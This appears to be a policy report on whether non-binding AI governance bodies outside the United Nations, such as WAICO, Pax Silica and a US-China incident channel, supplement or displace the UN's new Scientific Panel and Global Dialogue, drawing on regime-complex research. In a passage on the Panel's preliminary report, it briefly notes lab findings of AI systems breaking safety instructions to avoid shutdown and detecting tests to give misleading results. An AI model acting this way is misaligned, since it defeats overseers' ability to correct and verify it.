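# Can non-binding AI bodies coordinate risk management without replacing the United Nations?

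## The UN's work on AI and the bodies outside it

International work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) takes place both inside and outside the United Nations. All 193 member states have a seat at the UN, which since 2025 has had a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI. The summits, clubs and new organisations outside it are more loosely connected and have smaller memberships, and several of them say they support the UN and do not compete with it. Whether that can be true depends a good deal on what the UN itself does about AI, which is less than the names of its bodies suggest.

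### Non-binding bodies, supplements and replacement

A decision of an international body is binding if a state that ignores it breaks international law. A non-binding body is one whose decisions create no legal duty for its members. Even a body founded by treaty can be non-binding. The treaty brings the organisation into legal existence, usually with a headquarters and a secretariat, and may oblige members to pay dues, but states often grant the organisation only the power to recommend. For example, the UN Charter is a treaty and members owe money under it, yet most of what the UN General Assembly addresses to governments is recommendation. The Assembly's decisions do have force inside the UN, where it can create a panel, appoint the members and give the Secretary-General instructions.

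Non-binding agreements may still have legal effects, and international law may apply to them in some respects, according to Mathias Forteau, who studies such agreements for the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts (quoted by ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre). States also follow rules for non-legal reasons, such as money or the fear of exclusion.

In this report, a supplementary body is a body outside the UN that claims to add to the UN's work without replacing it. That claim can be sincere and still wrong. Replacement means that a UN process loses participants, tasks or authority to another body, which can happen without anyone abolishing the process. For example, if ministers stop attending a UN conference because they have already settled the matter elsewhere, replacement is under way even if everyone still praises the UN.

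### Six tasks

"Managing AI risk" is a loose phrase for at least six jobs:

- Assessing risks means gathering the evidence on what AI systems can do and what harm they cause. The UN's new panel does this in an annual report.
- Setting standards means agreeing on definitions and methods. In UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group that the UN formed in October 2023, the count of AI standards from the main international standards organisations rises from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024. Words like "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definition across them.
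- Testing means putting an AI model through trials. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report.
- Reporting means regular disclosure by developers or states of what they do about risk. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a voluntary scheme of this kind for AI companies.
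- Responding to emergencies means warning other governments and acting together once something has gone wrong, for instance when an AI-run cyberattack crosses borders.
- Building capacity means training, money and computing power for countries that lack them, such as help for a developing country that wants to run its own high-performance computers.

These jobs need law to very different degrees. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence ranked governance functions by "institutional hardness", with scientific consensus-building at the soft end, reporting and peer review near the hard end, and compliance and accountability the hardest. Participants in its consultations said that monitoring, verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for them. The Body also wrote that the UN need not perform every function exclusively,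 which left room for outside bodies, provided that everyone shared an understanding of the science and based their rules on some common ground.

### What the Assembly created

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, an annex to the Pact for the Future, and committed themselves to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They claimed only "an important role to play" for the UN, and aimed to advance AI governance in ways that "complement" international, regional and national efforts. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows Secretary-General António Guterres taking the same position a year later. He names the work of the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, among the efforts that the Dialogue will complement.

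The UN and the outside bodies each say that they supplement the other. These statements don't settle which one defers when two of them take up the same task.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Drawing on existing research, they produce one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" summary report a year and can add thematic briefs. The resolution does not entitle them to examine a company's model, demand data from a government, or tell companies or governments what to do.

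The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), "a platform to discuss international cooperation" for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and two Co-Chairs write a summary afterwards. The resolution does not ask governments to adopt that summary. The Co-Chairs of the 2027 session are also to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which then feed into a review of the Compact. These understandings would be the nearest thing to a negotiated product in the design, but they would not bind anyone either. Both bodies deal with civilian AI only, and the UN has to support them from existing resources and voluntary contributions.

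The Advisory Body had proposed two dialogue meetings a year, ad hoc reports on newly emerging risks, an exchange for AI standards, and a place where states could voluntarily share serious incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The resolution provides for only one meeting a year, with no standards exchange and no mention of incidents. So of the six tasks, the new UN bodies carry out risk assessment and hold discussions about some of the others. Other parts of the UN do practical work, such as the International Telecommunication Union, which writes technical standards, but neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can test a model, run a reporting scheme or manage an emergency.

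### The American objection

The United States once led on AI at the UN. In March 2024 it proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, a non-binding text that China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored, according to Armenpress' *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence resolution*. In September 2025, a month after the Assembly had agreed on the Panel and the Dialogue, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS traces the change to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the plan, the administration complained that international efforts tend towards burdensome regulation, carry cultural agendas foreign to American values and are open to Chinese influence. It preferred to spread American standards by exporting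 American technology.

The dispute came to a vote on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. The UN press account, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, records that the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Some 72 members did not vote, so the 117 were a large majority of those voting but a smaller majority of the membership. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one Russian nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. The European Union, Australia, Canada and South Korea welcomed the appointments. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer,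 the US delegate also criticised how the UN had chosen the members and said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

The United States still cooperates with other countries on AI. In June 2026 it hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its own non-binding initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and signed a joint statement on AI with 34 other countries, as Tanner and colleagues describe. It seems to object to bodies that claim authority over AI, especially ones it does not lead. Its vote against the UN's work still matters because it has most of the AI computing hardware.

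### The first report and the first session

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), released in July, states that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. The Panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory settings, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested and can produce misleading results, which weakens the methods governments would use to check them.

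Two of the Panel's findings bear directly on the division of labour between the UN and outside bodies. The first is that policymakers need evidence to make weighty decisions, but AI moves faster than research, so the evidence may arrive too late for them to act. The second is that most countries, including many with advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Both findings suggest a need for standing institutions that can test models quickly, and the UN has none. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work on evidence.

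Bengio, Ressa and their colleagues presented the report at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta (2026) therefore overstate the case when they write of an American "absence" in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but they are right that the country stayed at the edge of the event.

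Before the session, the organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first; most of the other groups put safety first. An outside body that offers training and computing power is therefore offering what governments most want from the UN, while one that tests frontier models does work the UN is in no position to do.

UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging convergence found by the Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Three concern the promise and risks of AI, the divides between countries, and human rights, with particular attention to children. The fourth, on institutions, is that no single government or company can govern AI alone, and that cooperation should "promote greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives". The Co-Chairs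 described the UN, with its universal membership, as "a distinctive convening platform" for this work. That makes the UN a place for other bodies to meet, but doesn't place it above them. The Co-Chairs gave no procedure by which an outside body would report to the Dialogue or adjust its plans to it.

The Dialogue's next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Co-Chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. No later session is scheduled. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

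### What an outside body could take away

Nothing in the UN framework on civilian AI therefore binds states' conduct. Aneja and Gupta criticise the Dialogue for lacking the legal authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments, and note that researchers had already documented many of the harms under discussion. An outside body could draw attention, attendance and authority away from the UN, but it could replace hardly any UN law on civilian AI because so little exists. Human rights treaties and the rest of international law apply to AI whatever a summit declares, and the 2024 AI treaty came from the Council of Europe, a regional organisation.

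This is only partly reassuring. A treaty regime can survive some years of neglect because its duties remain in force, but a discussion forum depends almost entirely on who attends and how seriously they take it. A decision on renewing the Dialogue is approaching, and governments that have come to prefer other venues could let it lapse without having to abolish it.

The UN's advantage over the AI bodies outside it is its membership. In 2024 the Advisory Body counted which countries took part in seven AI initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD's AI principles (2019), the G20's AI principles (2019), the group drafting the Council of Europe's treaty, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024). Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States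 took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. These included 48 of the 54 African states and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, but none of the 29 in the group of Western and other states.

The figure partly reflects which initiatives the Advisory Body counted. Its sample included the G7 and the G20, whose closed membership leaves out most countries, and excluded regional initiatives and the UN's own texts. The figure is also out of date. Every member state can attend the Global Dialogue, and 163 countries did. Outside the UN, the Shanghai organisation and Pax Silica have brought in states that did not belong to the older groups. However, taking part does not necessarily give a country influence. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), more than 100 countries still have no meaningful voice in AI governance, and one two-day session in Geneva is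 unlikely to have changed that.

### The outside bodies and five questions

Three AI cases matter most here. The first is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, pledging to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. The second is a group of mostly Western-led efforts that includes the AI summits that began at Bletchley, the network of government testing institutes attached to them, and the G7's reporting scheme. The third is military AI, which the Assembly kept out of the Panel's and the Dialogue's mandates and which has its own summits, known as REAIM. With this many venues, a state can pick the one likely to suit it best, a practice known as forum shopping.

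The AI bodies are too young to show how such arrangements end. Older ones, on money laundering, nuclear security, epidemics and climate, have had time to help or harm the UN bodies beside them. Five questions make the old and new cases comparable:

1. Which of the six tasks did the body actually do? Founding texts tend to list more than the staff ever take up.
2. Which UN body had the same task? If none did, there was little to replace.
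3. How were the two tied together? The tie may be a treaty, a seat at meetings, a shared secretariat or just a friendly sentence in a declaration.
4. What made members act without a legal duty? Money, publicity, pressure from peers and the threat of exclusion work differently, and some of them work only on weak states.
5. What happened to the UN body afterwards? The things to look for are who still attended, which tasks it kept, and whether governments still treated its word as the one that counted.

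## When overlapping bodies compete and when they complement each other

Political scientists have studied overlapping international bodies for about twenty years, mostly in trade, patents, energy and finance, and much of the early work was pessimistic. Pratt (2015), in *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes*, names the two usual complaints, that states exploit inconsistencies between rules and that several organisations spend money on the same job. But researchers have also found organisations that overlap for years with little harm to each other. We therefore can't tell from overlap alone whether an outside AI body will weaken the UN. That depends on what states get from each body and on whether anyone else cares which one they joined.

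### Using one body against another

In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Kal Raustiala and David Victor defined a "regime complex" as a set of overlapping regimes, none of which ranks above the others. A regime is the rules and organisations on one subject. Their case was the ownership of seeds and plant genes. The UN's food agency had treated these as a common heritage, the Convention on Biological Diversity gave states sovereign rights over them, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) required legal protection for new plant varieties. Nobody had the power to decide which rule took priority. Alter and Raustiala (2018) treat this lack of hierarchy, more than the number of bodies, as the central feature. AI governance fits the description because the UN offers to convene the other bodies and doesn't claim to rank above them.

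A state can exploit overlapping bodies in several ways. The mildest is forum shopping, which Marc Busch studied in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007). A government with a trade complaint can often choose between the WTO and a regional tribunal, and it considers both its chance of winning and the precedent a ruling would set. In 1996, for example, the United States challenged Canada's restrictions on foreign magazines at the WTO. The North American trade agreement would have been the obvious venue, but it exempted cultural industries. The United States won without trying to change the rules of either forum.

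Regime shifting is more ambitious. Laurence Helfer's *Regime Shifting* (2004) examines the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, which many developing countries disliked because of its effect on medicines and seeds. They took the subject to bodies on health, biodiversity, agriculture and human rights, where patent holders had less influence, worked out competing principles, and brought them back to the WTO. In 2001 WTO ministers declared that the agreement should not prevent members from protecting public health.

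If no existing body will do, dissatisfied states can found a new one. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call this competitive regime creation in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). For example, Germany, Denmark and Spain pushed for the International Renewable Energy Agency in the late 2000s because they thought the older International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power.

Founders' motives are a poor guide to whether a new body will weaken a UN process. Forum shoppers may leave UN meetings poorly attended even if they have nothing against the UN, and a body founded to challenge the UN may end up doing work the UN never did.

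### Sharing the work

Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude explain in *A Theory of Emerging Order Within Institutional Complexes* (2014) how competition can turn into a division of labour. When two organisations regulate the same subject and their rules conflict, members of both have to deal with the conflict. If most members are shared, they have a reason to let each organisation specialise in what it does better. This mechanism should therefore be weak between an American-led club and a Chinese-led one, which have few members in common, and stronger between either club and the UN, to which all their member states belong. Even then, shared membership may not be enough, because a state can belong to the UN and still not want it to work on AI, as the American vote against the Scientific Panel showed.

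An organisation can also defer to another by accepting its rules or decisions. In 2003 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) asked its members to follow the passport standards of the UN's civil aviation agency. Deferring in this way is more useful than praising another organisation in a preamble, because governments then have one standard to meet.

A third route is orchestration, the subject of *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015) by Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl. An organisation that has no power over the people it wants to influence recruits willing intermediaries that have some, and supports them with money, information or its endorsement. The UN Environment Programme did this when it backed the Global Reporting Initiative, a private body that writes standards for companies' environmental reports. The UN could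 support AI testing institutes in the same way. It would have little money to give them, so they would have to value its endorsement.

Arrangements like these often mix very different kinds of body. According to Faude (2021), formal intergovernmental organisations now govern most subjects alongside informal and private institutions. A summit series next to a UN panel is quite ordinary by that standard.

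### A state with two schemes to choose from

A small example shows when each outcome is likely. Body A runs a strict scheme that places a burden of 4 on a state that joins, in money and policy changes, and earns it recognition worth 6. Body B's scheme has a burden of 1 and earns recognition worth 4. The state can join either or both, and it picks the option with the highest value after subtracting the burden.

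| Condition | Net gain from A only | Net gain from B only | Net gain from both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B give the same recognition, so both together earn 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | B |
| A and B supply different goods, so both together earn 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Both |
| Outsiders honour only A's recognition | 2 | −1 | 1 | A |

When the two bodies offer the same thing, the state chooses the less burdensome one, even though A's recognition is worth more. If A is a UN process, the other body replaces it without anyone attacking the UN.

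When two bodies supply different things, the state joins both, which is the outcome supplementary bodies are meant to produce. This assumes that attending a second set of meetings takes no extra staff time, which is false for a country with three diplomats covering all of technology policy. If the extra staff time needed to belong to both bodies is worth more than 2 to the state, it does best by joining only B, even though A offers something B does not. Small delegations could therefore leave a UN process even if they support it.

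When outsiders such as banks, investors, customers or chip suppliers honour only A's recognition, B becomes a waste of money and the state accepts the stricter scheme. The state also accepts it if outsiders merely value B's recognition at less than 3, because B then nets less than 2. Such pressure has given force to some voluntary standards, including those on money laundering. However, it favours whichever body the outsiders trust, which may not be the UN.

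### From one state to many

*Race to the Bottom?* (Pratt 2018) models a general version of this argument. Each state has a policy it would choose on its own, between 0 (lax) and 1 (strict). An institution sets a minimum standard *s* and gives a benefit to every state that meets it. A state whose preferred policy *p* is below the standard loses *s* − *p* by complying, so it complies only if the benefit is larger than this loss.

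If 100 states are spread evenly along the scale and one institution offers a benefit of 0.3 for meeting a standard of 0.6, the 40 states above 0.6 comply without changing anything. The 30 states between 0.3 and 0.6 tighten their policies, and the other 30 do not, because the change required outweighs the benefit. If a second institution offers the same benefit for a standard of 0.2, the 30 states that would have tightened their policies no longer do so, because they already qualify there. Only the 20 states below 0.2 tighten theirs. The number of states complying with at least one institution rises from 70 to 100, but fewer states change their behaviour, and they change it by less on average. Membership figures for a new AI body could likewise overstate its effect on behaviour.

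The result changes if stricter institutions give larger benefits, because some states then find the high standard worth meeting. Pratt shows that adding institutions increases the number of states that adjust if the strictest one offers an extra reward, relative to the original, that exceeds the basic reward every institution gives. He describes two situations in which stricter institutions give larger benefits. One is reciprocity, as in trade, where a deeper agreement opens more foreign markets. The other is signalling, where the aim is to convince an audience. His example is election observers. In 2013 the Southern African Development Community called Zimbabwe's election "free and peaceful" despite widespread evidence of misconduct, so its approval convinces fewer people than that of the stricter OSCE.

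By contrast, a $20 million development loan pays for the same project whichever bank lends it, so governments can look for the bank with the mildest conditions. In the 1980s the Inter-American Development Bank lent to Argentina on terms that the World Bank would not accept, according to a former World Bank vice president whom Pratt interviewed.

In AI, computing power and training look a lot like loans. A cluster of chips runs just as well whoever paid for it, so governments could easily leave a UN capacity-building programme for a more generous or less demanding one. That is awkward because governments ranked capacity-building first before the Geneva session. Testing looks more like election observation, since a certificate that an AI model is safe is worth little if everyone knows that the examiners pass every model.

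### What the large samples show

Pratt tested the argument on both of his examples. For elections, he used 5,439 state-years (one state in one year) from 1980 to 2015 and counted how many monitoring organisations each state could have invited, from 1 to 11. He measured election quality with an eight-point score from Polity, a widely used dataset on political systems. He then compared states that had just gained another possible monitor with similar states that had not, matching them on the previous three years and on the size and wealth of their economies. The matching left 1,901 observations. Election quality rose in the states with a new option and stayed flat in the others.

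The analysis of development banks started with 1,428 state-years, of which 796 remained after matching, and used an index of how far a government's regulation favours private business. An additional bank made no measurable difference to that index.

The election result is more informative than the development bank result, because Pratt had predicted that more banks would have either no effect or a bad one, and only a beneficial effect would have contradicted that. The election study is less than conclusive, though, because new monitors may arrive just when a region is becoming more democratic for other reasons. Pratt assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the matching makes this more plausible but doesn't prove it. The published version, *Value differentiation, policy change and cooperation in international regime complexes* (Pratt, 2023), pairs election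 observation with forest carbon offsets instead of development banks.

A second large study, *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (Pratt, 2018), used more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations working on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring to record where one organisation deferred to another by accepting its authority. Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to write rules on separate parts of the subject, as the division-of-labour theory predicts. Efficiency was only part of the reason for deference. In the corrected results of statistical models with up to 3,718 observations, organisations with weaker member states also tended to defer to those with stronger ones.

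Richard Clark's *Pool or Duel?* (2021) reached a related conclusion, that international lenders are more likely to pool their resources when their leading member states are geopolitically aligned. Both findings cast doubt on an arrangement in which American-led and Chinese-led AI bodies are supposed to fit together under the UN. Deference seems to follow power, while the UN's claim to it rests on including all countries. Somewhat more encouragingly, Elsig, Kim and colleagues argue that sets of institutions become more hierarchical as they grow and develop more links. The AI bodies may therefore form a hierarchy over time, though the theory doesn't predict that the UN would lead it.

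### Cybercrime rules moved towards the UN

States also leave forums other than the UN. The Council of Europe drafted the first international treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention of 2001, with help from the United States and Japan. Countries outside the Council can join only if they are invited and the existing parties consent. Russia, then a member of the Council, refused to sign. It objected in particular to a clause that in some cases lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without going through that country's government. Several large developing countries complained that they had no part in writing the treaty.

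Russia took the matter to the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a new convention. The United States and the European Union voted against. This was regime shifting of the kind Helfer described, in this case into the UN.

The states that lost that vote still joined the negotiations, which lasted years, and got a good deal of language from the Budapest Convention into the new text. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Human rights groups and technology companies still object that it gives governments broad surveillance powers with weak safeguards.

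Meanwhile, the Budapest Convention kept growing, and both Brazil and Nigeria joined it in 2022, during the UN negotiations. Its parties' police forces already had working contacts and trusted each other, which a new treaty could not provide immediately. The two conventions overlap heavily in their text, but for now they offer somewhat different benefits, and a state can belong to both. Unlike the AI bodies, both are binding treaties, and a state that ratifies one can't leave it as easily as it can skip a summit.

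### One central AI body or many

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the case for a single AI organisation in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body can gather political power, and it saves governments the expense of running and attending many smaller ones. But it is slow to build and may be brittle, which could leave the world stuck with a bad design as the technology changes. It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules discourage states from joining.

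Cihon, Maas and Kemp were more ambivalent about forum shopping. A well-designed central body could deter it, but it can also be useful, for instance when the established forum is blocked. Scattered institutions sometimes organise themselves, and the three thought that a poor central body could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to last in any case, and recommended monitoring whether the institutions were organising themselves or were simply inadequate.

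AI governance remains fragmented. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg counted more than 100 bodies in the field in 2025. Their count doesn't distinguish bodies that duplicate each other from those that specialise, but it shows how much choice governments have. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a 2023 survey that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Natorski also points to the paradox that frameworks keep multiplying while only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones. Companies and civil society attend many of these meetings, but in Natorski's account governments still decide on the agenda, the negotiations and what happens afterwards. The governments that created this fragmentation would therefore have to agree to end it.

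Some experts still want the UN at the centre. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a mostly Chinese group co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, recommends a UN-centred system. It partly blames export controls for the shrinking room for cooperation. It also welcomes the Shanghai organisation as a Chinese contribution, so its support for the UN does not rule out new bodies outside it.

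The case for centralising risk assessment is fairly good, since doing so needs no treaty and benefits from including scientists from many countries. Centralising rules is harder to justify, because a UN regulator without the United States would leave out the country with most of the computing power, and one that the United States would accept today would probably have very little to enforce.

### Where Washington and Beijing take AI

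The United States puts its effort into its own group, Pax Silica, which covers the AI supply chain from minerals to chips and data centres. It began on 12 December 2025, when the United States signed a declaration with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom (Hudson Institute, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and by August the group had 25 signatories (ITIF, *Pax Silica Timeline*, 2026).

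The UN cannot offer secure access to chips, so a state loses nothing there by joining Pax Silica. But Pax Silica has begun to cover AI policy as well. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the joint AI statement from its June summit commits the signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces a further declaration, signed by ten participants on 15 November 2026, that proposes five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on security and resilience. Those subjects are much closer to what governments discuss at the Global Dialogue, so the two forums could become substitutes on them.

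China backs several forums. It supports a central role for the UN, it founded the Shanghai organisation, and in November its ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join that organisation, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports. Observers see the organisation as a competitor to Pax Silica, but not every government chooses between them. Kazakhstan belongs to the Shanghai organisation and is also listed as a Pax Silica member in Combs (2026), *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Kazakhstan behaves like the state in the second row of the table, though one country is thin evidence.

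The United States and China have turned to each other to address the most dangerous AI risks. They had tried this before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

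The new attempt dates from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,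 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, in The Straits Times, quotes analysts who welcomed the two countries' talks, but it also reports doubts that such mistrustful rivals would use an alert system. To send an alert, each country would have to admit to an accident that the other could exploit.

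The incident channel takes no task away from the UN, because the Assembly never gave its new AI bodies any role in emergencies. Two governments can also warn each other faster than 193 can. The Chinese foreign ministry sees no conflict between the bilateral talks and the UN's work. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, its spokesman praises the talks and calls for a central UN role in the same answer. The talks pose more of a risk to the UN's authority. If the two countries with most of the computing power agree on how to test models, the other governments will be discussing a finished arrangement in New York. They would also depend on Washington or Beijing to warn them about an incident that might affect them.

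## Legal ties between an outside organisation and the United Nations

States are free to cooperate and found new organisations outside the UN. The United States and China, for example, did not need the UN's permission to set up their channel for AI incidents. An organisation founded outside the UN can still form close or loose ties with it.

| Tie | Who decides | What it obliges | What it leaves free |
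|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agency | The UN's Economic and Social Council and the agency negotiate; the General Assembly approves | Reports and consultation, on agreed terms | The agency's membership, budget and decisions |
| Related organisation | The organisation's governing body and the General Assembly | Whatever the two sides write into a relationship agreement | Everything else |
| Exchange of letters | The heads of the two organisations | Cooperation, usually in general terms | Nearly all of the organisation's work |
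| Observer status | The General Assembly, at a member state's request | Nothing of substance | All of the organisation's work |
| Memorandum between secretariats | The heads of the secretariats | Joint work by staff | The conduct of member states |
| Endorsement by resolution | The General Assembly or the Security Council | Nothing, unless the Security Council makes it binding on states | The design of the outside scheme |
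| No tie | Nobody | Nothing | Everything |

### From specialised agency to no tie

The specialised agencies include the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Telecommunication Union and the International Monetary Fund. Article 57 of the United Nations Charter limits this status to organisations founded by agreement between governments, with "wide international responsibilities" in fields such as health, education and the economy. Article 63 sets out the procedure for admitting them. The Charter only lets the UN make recommendations to these agencies, arrange to receive regular reports and take part in their meetings without a vote. Article 59 also lets the UN start negotiations for a new agency, so states could create one for AI this way if enough of them wanted it. The agencies have their own convention on legal immunities, which the Union of International Associations' *International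 Associations Statutes Series* reproduces.

A related organisation has a relationship agreement with the UN but is not a specialised agency. The Charter has no article on this status, so the terms vary. UNCITRAL's *Advisory Centre as a related organization of the United Nations* (2025), a paper from the UN's trade law commission, describes how a planned centre on investment disputes could gain the status. An agreement typically covers coordination, attendance at each other's meetings, reporting and staff matters such as the use of UN travel documents. Some agreements require very little. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, for example, "may" report to the UN when it thinks fit. The status also does not bring uniform legal protection. The International Organization for Migration, which signed its agreement in 2016, relies for its immunities on separate deals with individual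 states, which differ widely across its 175 members.

The WTO keeps more distance from the UN. In September 1995, its Director-General and the UN Secretary-General exchanged letters setting out a framework for cooperation. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) "took note with satisfaction" of the letters that December, according to its *Arrangements governing the framework for cooperation* (1995). The United Nations (2001) later printed them in its Treaty Series as a "global arrangement on cooperation", so an agreement as modest as an exchange of letters may still have legal standing.

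Observers have a standing invitation to the General Assembly's sessions and can take part in its work, but they can't vote. In 1994 the United States asked the Assembly to restrict observer status, warning that further exceptions would leave no basis for deciding which organisations qualified. The Assembly then confined the status to states and to intergovernmental organisations "whose activities cover matters of interest to the Assembly" (UN General Assembly, *Question of criteria for granting of observer status in the General Assembly*, 1994). It has still made exceptions, for instance for the International Olympic Committee in 2009. In practice an organisation needs a member state to request the status for it. Djibouti did this in July 2026 for an assembly of parliamentarians from French-speaking countries, with the support of five other states (United Nations, *Observer status for the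 Parliamentary Assembly of la Francophonie*).

Secretariats can also make their own arrangements. In 2015 the heads of the WTO and of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, signed a declaration on closer cooperation, according to tralac's *WTO and UNCTAD sign declaration on increased cooperation on trade and development* (2015). The police organisation INTERPOL and the WHO signed a more specific agreement in October 2026. WAM's *INTERPOL, WHO sign agreement to strengthen global health* (2026) lists joint work on unusual biological events, organ trafficking and preparations for mass gatherings.

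The United Nations can endorse an outside scheme by resolution even if the scheme is not an organisation. The Kimberley Process, which certifies that rough diamonds do not finance rebel groups, began in 2003 without a founding treaty. The General Assembly regularly passes resolutions supporting it, and the country chairing it reports back to the Assembly. The Security Council can require states to act, but it has usually backed outside standards on money laundering without requiring states to follow them. Groups such as the G7 have no formal tie to the United Nations, although the Secretary-General often attends their summits as a guest.

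### The atomic energy agreement of 1957

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. The United Nations (1957) recognised it as "an autonomous international organization" in a relationship agreement that also sets out each body's obligations to the other.

The IAEA must report on its activities to every regular session of the General Assembly. It must notify the Security Council whenever its work raises a question within the Council's competence. If a state fails to comply with its safeguards obligations, the IAEA must report the case to both bodies.

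The UN Secretary-General may attend the IAEA's General Conference and Board of Governors. The IAEA's Director General may attend the UN General Assembly's plenary meetings for consultation and take part in its committees, but needs an invitation to attend the Security Council. Neither official has a vote. Each organisation can propose agenda items to the other. The Director General has to put a UN proposal on a provisional agenda, while the Secretary-General only has to bring an IAEA proposal to the attention of the relevant UN organ.

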